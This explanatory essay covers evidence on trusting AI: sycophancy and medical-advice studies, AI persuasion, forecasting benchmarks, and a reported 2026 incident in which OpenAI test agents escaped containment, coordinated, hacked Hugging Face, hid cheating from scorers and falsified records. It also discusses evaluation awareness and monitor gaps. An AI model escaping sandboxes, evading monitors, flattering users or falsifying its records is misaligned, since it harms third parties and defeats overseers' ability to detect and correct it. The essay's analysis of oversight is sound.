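Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. It matters most for personal advice, where people often want an outside opinion and have no fact to check the answer against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

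Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The Decoder describes a post from somebody who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish with them. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Across 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

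Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint of the paper, one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

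After the live chats, people who had used the flattering version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the chatbot's ability 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher, and said they were more likely to use it again. In their letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of the participants who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

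The imagined disputes allow a version of the causal test because the forum's verdict can be used to judge the advice. People trusted the flattering reply more even though it was worse by that standard, whereas Tom's trust only stayed the same when his assistant got worse.

That conclusion depends on the Reddit voters being right about the disputes. The live experiment is weaker evidence of unwarranted trust, because nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. Its instructions also set the chatbot's verdict in advance, so neither version was a competent adviser. The experiment had no neutral version for comparison, so the difference may come partly from people giving lower ratings to a chatbot that told them they were unreasonable.

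In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written every reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much. The wariness of AI that Americans report to pollsters may therefore protect them less than one would hope.

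Developers partly train chatbots on users' ratings, and users in these experiments rated flattering replies higher. Such training can make a chatbot's advice worse while leading users to trust it more, and Cheng and colleagues think it probably already has. They tested the models between March and August 2025. Developers may have reduced the flattery since, but a company that does so risks losing users to competitors whose chatbots flatter more.

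### Medical knowledge lost in conversation

A chatbot can also fail to help someone even when it can produce the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine falling ill. Doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a web search.

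They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in at most about a third of cases. People without chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The two groups were about equally likely to choose the right course of action, and most people in both chose wrongly.

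In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out important symptoms. The models also misread some messages and gave inconsistent advice. Two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even more information was lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In their final answers, participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than if they had picked at random. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

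The comparison may be a little unfair to the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included any one relevant condition, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to score. The participants also weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or be too frightened to. But the web searchers did better on the same scenarios with the same scoring.

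A chatbot's ability to pass a medical exam doesn't show that it can help people with their symptoms. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

These conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users will do better too. A newer model might ask better questions, so that users leave out less of the information it needs, but they would still have to recognise the right suggestion.

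### A persuader that outdoes the experts

Believing a chatbot only when it makes a good case offers less protection if the chatbot can make a convincing case for anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The AI systems included 2026 models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

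Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

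AI seems to have beaten the debaters mainly by saying more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned for coaching. These limits cut the number of checkable claims AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

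Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This changes how much weight people should give to being convinced. Suppose a speaker convinces listeners 60% of the time when a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false. A listener who knows these rates and starts with even odds should, once convinced, put the chance that the claim is true at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or 67%. A more persuasive speaker might convince her 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. Being convinced should then raise her estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%, even though this speaker convinces more people.

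Similarly, if millions of people came to believe that AI "knows best", as in Carlini's question, their agreement would be weak evidence that AI is accurate unless something other than AI's own arguments had convinced them.

The experiments don't show that chatbots mislead people more than human advocates do. Some models' claims were more accurate on average than the humans', and a listener who hears many true facts ends up better informed. The researchers had also told the models to persuade. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, although a company could add one without users knowing. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody yet knows what happens when people talk to the same chatbot every day.

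### Remedies that separate right answers from wrong ones

A change to a chatbot's design makes trust better placed if it leads people to rely more on the chatbot's right answers, less on its wrong ones, or both. Making people warier of all its answers doesn't achieve this, because they then reject right answers along with wrong ones.

Citations can help readers, but mainly those who open them. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), a study from before most chatbots gave links, compared people who saw retrieved evidence with people who read a model's explanation. It found that people who read explanations were less confident than those who saw evidence, whether their judgements were right or wrong, but both groups were too confident in their wrong judgements. A list of links may similarly make readers overconfident if they treat it as a sign of quality, and the news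 audit found serious sourcing faults in 31% of answers.

Good links make checking quick for readers who open them. Suppose that 20% of answers contain a serious error, and that reading the source takes a minute, worth $1, and exposes half of those errors. Reading the source would then catch an error in 10% of answers (0.5 × 0.2), so it is worthwhile whenever an error would cost the reader more than $1 / 0.1, or $10.

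There is better evidence that it helps when chatbots state their uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues looked at cases where a model's wording happened to match its confidence, so that it sounded unsure when its confidence was low. In these cases people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence in the answers was closer to the models' real accuracy. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

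Outside an experiment, people can check a chatbot's answers, and knowing which ones are doubtful helps them decide which to check. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, each error costs $500, and a $50 check catches 80% of errors. Checking an answer prevents an average of only $40 in losses (0.8 × 0.1 × $500), so a user who can't tell which answers are doubtful should check none of them. Suppose instead that the assistant marks a fifth of its answers as unsure, and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is still 10%, but checking a marked answer prevents an average of $160 in losses. By checking only the marked answers, the user saves a net average of $22 per answer across all answers.

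If an assistant is unsure enough, it should decline to answer. Let *G* be what the user gains from a right answer and *L* what she loses from a wrong one. An answer she will act on without checking is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be at least 80% sure before answering. An assistant that is 70% sure could reasonably answer a quiz question but should decline to give the dose of a medicine. The assistants in the news audit refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. More refusals would help only if they fell mostly on questions the assistant would have got wrong, since the user loses *G*, the benefit of a right answer, whenever the assistant refuses a question it would have got right.

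Prompts to check are the weakest remedy when they appear under every answer, because a standing notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't show which answers contain them. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with labelling replies as coming from an AI suggests that such a notice could lower people's stated trust without making the replies less influential. A prompt that appears only beside doubtful or dangerous answers should work better, for the same reason that stated uncertainty does.

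In medicine, the more useful prompt may be a request for missing symptoms before the chatbot answers. In 7 of the 16 conversations that began with incomplete information, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model had asked. A chatbot that always asked would probably catch some of the missed diagnoses. Its developer would have to test it with real people to find out how many, because simulated patients are too easy to help. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did with the same chatbots.

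## The Hugging Face breach and the limits of testing AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run programs, visit websites and work through a long task with little supervision. People can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent acts on their behalf, often before anyone has reviewed its plan. The user relies on the agent both to finish the task and to stay within the limits she has set. Jacovi and Miller would call these separate contracts, so a high score for skill is no evidence that an agent will respect its limits.

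In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had told them to do this. The breach weakened the argument that developers can safely catch an agent's misbehavior in tests before anyone depends on it, because the harm happened during a test and OpenAI was slow to notice.

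### From the first warning to the pauses

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents communicating and using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and tests resume within days |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
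| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a group of outside investigators publish separate reports |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got its own alert three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. It could have known much sooner, since one of its teams had seen the warning signs about six weeks before the breach, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant.

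OpenAI also had monitors, programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not run during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour, so the claim doesn't show how well the monitors it had in July would have done.

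The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

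A single fault in Waymo's shared software can affect thousands of cars, and these agents also influenced each other. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board during the attack took part. OpenAI found some that refused because they considered the attack unethical.

Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents wanted the answers to the test, and Fortune (2026) gives the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Their account is probably better, because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems.

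In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 20 September an agent escaped again during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, according to a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that OpenAI then paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools.

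The problem extends beyond one test and one company. In June, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without permission during training, and in September OpenAI apologised for not telling the authorities sooner. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Americans' expectations of harm from AI in their daily lives hardly changed over the summer, but people who let agents work unsupervised have more reason to change their minds.

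### Why a clean test may not predict good conduct

A test shows how an agent behaves under the test's conditions, and small differences in those conditions can greatly change its behavior. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some of the tasks were impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other during the breach. An agent that behaves perfectly on solvable tasks may therefore look for ways to cheat when given one it cannot solve. Users will sometimes assign impossible tasks by mistake, so a test that leaves them out would miss a likely cause of misbehavior.

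Bad behavior in a test can also overstate the danger in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the July tests without many of the protections in its public products. It later found that adding ChatGPT's instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the computers around it in the same hacking test. The figure comes from OpenAI's own test, but it is a good reason not to judge ChatGPT by the breach. It is less reassuring about internal research models, which had no such protections in July.

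A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, to train two models not to take covert actions such as withholding or distorting information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that covert actions by o3 fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But evaluation awareness rose during training, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, and it is unclear how much would remain when they did not recognise one.

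The breach was a different kind of failure because the agents knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway. Many thought a scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they looked for ways to hide the cheating. In fact, OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer. Awareness of a test therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and it can make behaviour depend on what the model expects the test to check.

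It can also make the records less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. The false entries they found were small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system misbehaves only when it believes nobody is observing it. If it recognises every test, that chance is still 10% after it passes 1,000 tests, or a million more, because a system that always behaves well would have produced the same results.

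Now suppose that each test independently has a 1% chance of going unrecognised, in which case the system misbehaves and the testers see it. The chance of 1,000 clean tests from such a system is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. In general, if *p* is the starting chance that the system is of this kind, *q* the chance that a test exposes it, and *n* the number of clean tests, the chance that remains is

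*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and *q* at 1%, this comes to about 5 in a million. So the same 1,000 results can be almost worthless or almost conclusive, depending on a number that the results do not provide.

| How well the system recognises tests | Chance left after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| It recognises every test | 10% |
| Each test has a 0.1% chance of going unrecognised | 3.9% |
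| Each test has a 1% chance of going unrecognised | 5 in a million |
| As above, but the tests are ten designs repeated 100 times each, and it recognises all copies of a design or none | 9.1% |
| There is a 20% chance that it recognises every test, and otherwise each has a 1% chance of going unrecognised | 2.2% |

The second and third rows show why rising evaluation awareness matters. If training reduces the chance that a system fails to recognise a test from 1% to 0.1%, the same clean record goes from nearly conclusive evidence to weak evidence. Repeating a test adds little if the system can recognise its design, which is a problem because rerunning a test is much easier than inventing a new one.

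The last row is the most realistic, because a system might recognise every test. That possibility accounts for almost all of the remaining 2.2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot reduce it. Testers would have to make tests harder to tell from real work, or find evidence that doesn't depend on fooling the system, such as by secretly monitoring its real work or better understanding how it works internally.

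The 10% starting figure is only an illustration, and the formula covers only one way of going wrong. A system with no tendency to hide anything could pass every test and then go wrong on an impossible task that the testers had left out.

### What outsiders can check

Most people can't run these tests, so they depend on assurance, which is evidence they can use without inspecting a system themselves. We can use the breach to compare forms of assurance by asking whether each could have brought the late May warning to someone willing to act on it.

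| Form of assurance | What it could reveal | Who checks it | Could it have surfaced the May warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | How a model did in tests before its release | Mainly the developer | No, because the main model was not for release |
| Embedded evaluators | Unreleased models, training records and monitoring | Outside researchers, on terms agreed with the developer | Yes, if they could talk freely to staff |
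| Safety case | The claims on which safety depends, and the evidence for them | Whoever the developer lets examine it | Yes, if staff had to revise it when a claim failed |
| Incident reporting | Failures that somebody has noticed | The developer first, then victims and officials | Yes, if near misses counted |
| Audit required by law | Whether a company does what the law requires | An outside auditor | Only if it covered internal tests and came in time |

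A system card is a developer's account of a model's tests and their results, and outsiders often cannot confirm it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not check whether the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked. The public had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had fixed the problems the institute found.

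An outside evaluation can also reassure people more than it should. METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, about two weeks before copies of that model took part in the breach. METR had set out to measure the model's skill at software tasks, not to predict its conduct. But a reader who knew only that independent experts had examined the model might have taken that as evidence that it would behave well. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

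Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and can examine its models before release. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will look for models that could secretly work against their developers, and that METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training.

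These subjects are useful, especially monitoring, because OpenAI's monitors were not running in July. But the evaluators' access is narrower than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to, and that Transluce gets only approved models, documents and researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages.

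That restriction matters because one team knew about the May warning and others understood it poorly. An evaluator who could read the team's messages might have come across it, while one who interviewed approved staff about an agreed topic probably wouldn't have. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes, it seems rightly, that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

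As of December 2026, it is too early to judge the pilots by their findings. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo's lasts four months. The August investigation gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve on limited terms. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and produced a detailed account after six days on site. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records and invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate.

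But OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered. The two sides agreed on its seven questions, six of them close to ones the investigators had proposed earlier and one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the internal model themselves. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Those questions matter most for predicting how such agents will behave in use. According to The Decoder, METR has said that investigators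 must be able to run the models, search the training data and interview staff to do a thorough investigation.

A safety case might have helped OpenAI's own staff most. As Waymo did when arguing that its cars are safe enough to deploy, OpenAI would have had to state the claims its July tests depended on, including that the agents could not reach the internet and could not communicate. The observation in late May contradicted both claims. If a named person had been responsible for stopping the tests when a claim failed, the warning would have been harder to overlook. But a safety case that stays inside the company is still only the company's opinion. The November pilots partly address this, since OpenAI says it chose the access so that outside evaluators could assess important safety claims.

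Incident reports have already revealed more than any system card did, but they are incomplete. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but by then had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

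A company that looks hard for failures and publishes them will seem more dangerous than a competitor that does neither. Voluntary reporting therefore puts the companies with the most useful reports at a disadvantage. A law requiring all companies to report to the same standard would remove this disadvantage.

Audits under Illinois SB 315 have the advantage of being required by law, and California's auditor registry can help the public see who is qualified to carry them out. But neither is much use unless auditors can examine internal models, choose whom to interview and publish unwelcome findings. An auditor who saw only released products would have had little chance of predicting the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model carried out most of it.

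The White House accord that major AI companies signed in September is nonbinding, but it may have had some effect. OpenAI says the November pilots support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Voluntary terms also let companies and researchers try out new methods before legislators write them into law. But a company can narrow or abandon a voluntary arrangement when the findings become embarrassing, which is when outsiders need it most. By contrast, OpenAI gave California's figure of more than 80 incidents to an attorney general's office that could take the company to court.

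### Two readings of the disclosures

On one reading, the disclosures show that AI agents are not yet trustworthy enough to work unsupervised where they could do serious harm. Agents broke rules they understood, in several settings, and new safeguards did not prevent another escape in September. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests. Many of the incidents involved reduced safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about an ordinary product that books travel or edits code, but they are still strong evidence against relying on an agent's good conduct alone.

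The other reading is that institutions are learning to find and report failures. OpenAI published an unflattering account of its own mistakes and let outsiders write another. In July, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had broken into another company, but in September, according to California's complaint, it noticed the escape within minutes.

According to the same complaint, the September run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts if they could not show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It is unclear whether this alert was that severe, but detection had evidently improved faster than the ability to stop an agent.

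Both readings can be true, since one is about the systems and the other is about the people monitoring them. The evidence for the first is stronger. Hugging Face found the July attack before OpenAI did, and two outside testing partners found further incidents that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Institutions that depend on victims and partners to find failures cannot yet give users much reason to trust the systems.

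Incident reports can increase because agents get worse, because people look harder for failures, or because there are more agents, so the number of reports alone can't show whether agents are getting worse. If reports doubled while agents did ten times as much work, the rate would fall by 80%. To make that rate possible to calculate, companies would have to publish how much their agents are used as well as how often they fail, as Waymo does with its mileage.

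An independent search of the same records would help show how many failures go unnoticed. Suppose a company has found 80 incidents and an outside team, without seeing the company's list, finds 40. If 32 of those 40 are also on the list, the company seems to have found 80% of the detectable incidents, which suggests a total of 100. If only 8 are on the list, the estimated total is about 400. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous incidents, and neither search can find what an agent has successfully hidden.

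Evaluators could also plant harmless violations in a company's test records and measure how many its staff catch and how quickly they respond. If the staff caught nearly all of them, outside searches found little new, and the rate of real incidents fell, people would have good reason to trust both the agents and the people who monitor them. If the staff did well but the incident rate stayed high, the second reading would be right about the institutions, and the agents would still need close supervision.

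## AI forecasters and decisions that cannot be checked in time

Planting violations is a good test of a company's monitoring because the evaluators know what they planted. Nobody knows the right answers to the largest decisions on which people might want AI's advice, such as whether to sign a treaty or how to prepare for an ageing population. Forecasts of near events fall in between, because the answer is unknown when the forecast is made but can be checked a few months later. Forecasting is therefore a good way to test how far a record of good judgement can justify relying on AI.

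### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. A forecaster gives an event a probability *p*, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is

(*p* − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Ana gives every event a 50% chance, so her average score is 0.25. Ben gives 50 events a 90% chance, and 45 of them happen. He gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 5 of them happen. His average score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. Both are calibrated, because events happen as often as their probabilities imply, but people can use only Ben's forecasts to decide which events to prepare for.

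The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* expects a score of

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when she reports what she believes. If *q* is the true chance, the second term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a forecast by an agent that FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, built on Claude Opus 4.6. The question, dated October 2025, was whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million primary ballots by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million, but then dismissed the ratio as unstable and forecast a 25% chance. Turnout passed 2 million, so the forecast scored 0.56, where lower is better and a forecast of 75% would have scored 0.06. This single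 case proves little about the agent's forecasts in general, especially since it came from a review of the worst ones. But it shows that a forecast can contradict the analysis behind it, which people who read only the final number would miss.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions, half about data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the start-up Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, the superforecasters'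 Brier score on those questions had been about 0.039 and the best AI's 0.059 (lower is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time, but a test with too few questions can give that result even when a real difference exists. The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, so FRI had to adjust for the different questions that newer AI systems faced. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams, and that they hardly updated their forecasts. The objection is fair, even though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for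 autumn 2026.

For each market question, both the humans and the AI systems could see the market price from ten days before forecasts were due, so the results mostly measure what a forecaster can add to a price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying that price. Scores run from 0 to 100, and Epoch AI notes that an uninformed guess gets 50.

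| Forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than the copied price. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due and found none that demonstrably beat it, after allowing for the number of tests. That comparison is harsh, because this price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters had been given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass if it were the only entry tested. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them that way because other people had singled them out first. That reason is more convincing for the superforecasters, who were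 an obvious choice for comparison, than for Cassi, which drew attention by topping the same leaderboard.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reaches the conclusion in its title after examining 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Without the price, the baseline models scored barely better than a guess, but they lacked the research tools of the best entries. When an event has a busy market, a user could read the price instead of asking an AI. AI forecasters are most useful where there is no market, and the market questions give little evidence about how well they do there.

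The *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that the system matched the market while relying heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did slightly better than the market in September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut and the market's probability was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 92% would have scored 0.006, compared with their 0 (lower is better), and such a small advantage on one decision could come from boldness alone.

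The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison because it hides the human forecasts from the bots. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the site, answer a random sample of the bots' questions about events in the coming months. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions cannot earn a bot its place on the team. It combines each team's forecasts and scores the bots on yes-or-no questions by

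100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the answer that turned out to be right. The last column of the table translates each average score into an example.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability for the right answer if the professionals gave it 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
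| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The spring result came from 99 questions, and Metaculus gives it a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In the table's example, that interval runs from 76% to 82%, so a large gap in either direction is unlikely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports an even closer result for the summer.

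The bots had some advantages. They forecast in the last hour and a half of the professionals' three-day window, when they had the latest news, and they could search the web, where they might find public odds on similar events. Choosing a good bot also matters a lot. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to humans and machines. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and luck considerably affects the rankings. According to Astral Codex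 Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, only four of the previous season's top ten were in the top ten again midway through this Cup. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results.

Profits are even harder to interpret as evidence of skill. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. In a fair game, the chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times is at most 1 in 55,000, but if a million people had each bet $35 as boldly as possible, about 18 of them could have won as much by luck. Few people bet like that, so skill probably played a large part. Tournaments are still better evidence because they also record the losers.

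### What a short record justifies

These results justify deferring to the best AI forecasters on questions like those in the tournaments, about events a few months away. Whether to pay for a human opinion as well depends on the stakes. If it costs *c* to prevent a loss of *L*, prevention is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above *c* / *L*. An error of *d* in the estimated chance matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of *c* / *L*, and it then costs at most *d* × *L* on average.

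Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000, while one from FutureSearch's AI costs a few dollars. If $100,000 is at stake, the human forecast could be worth its price only if it corrected the AI's estimate by more than ten percentage points. Nothing in Metaculus's results suggests that professionals would improve on a good bot team by that much on average.

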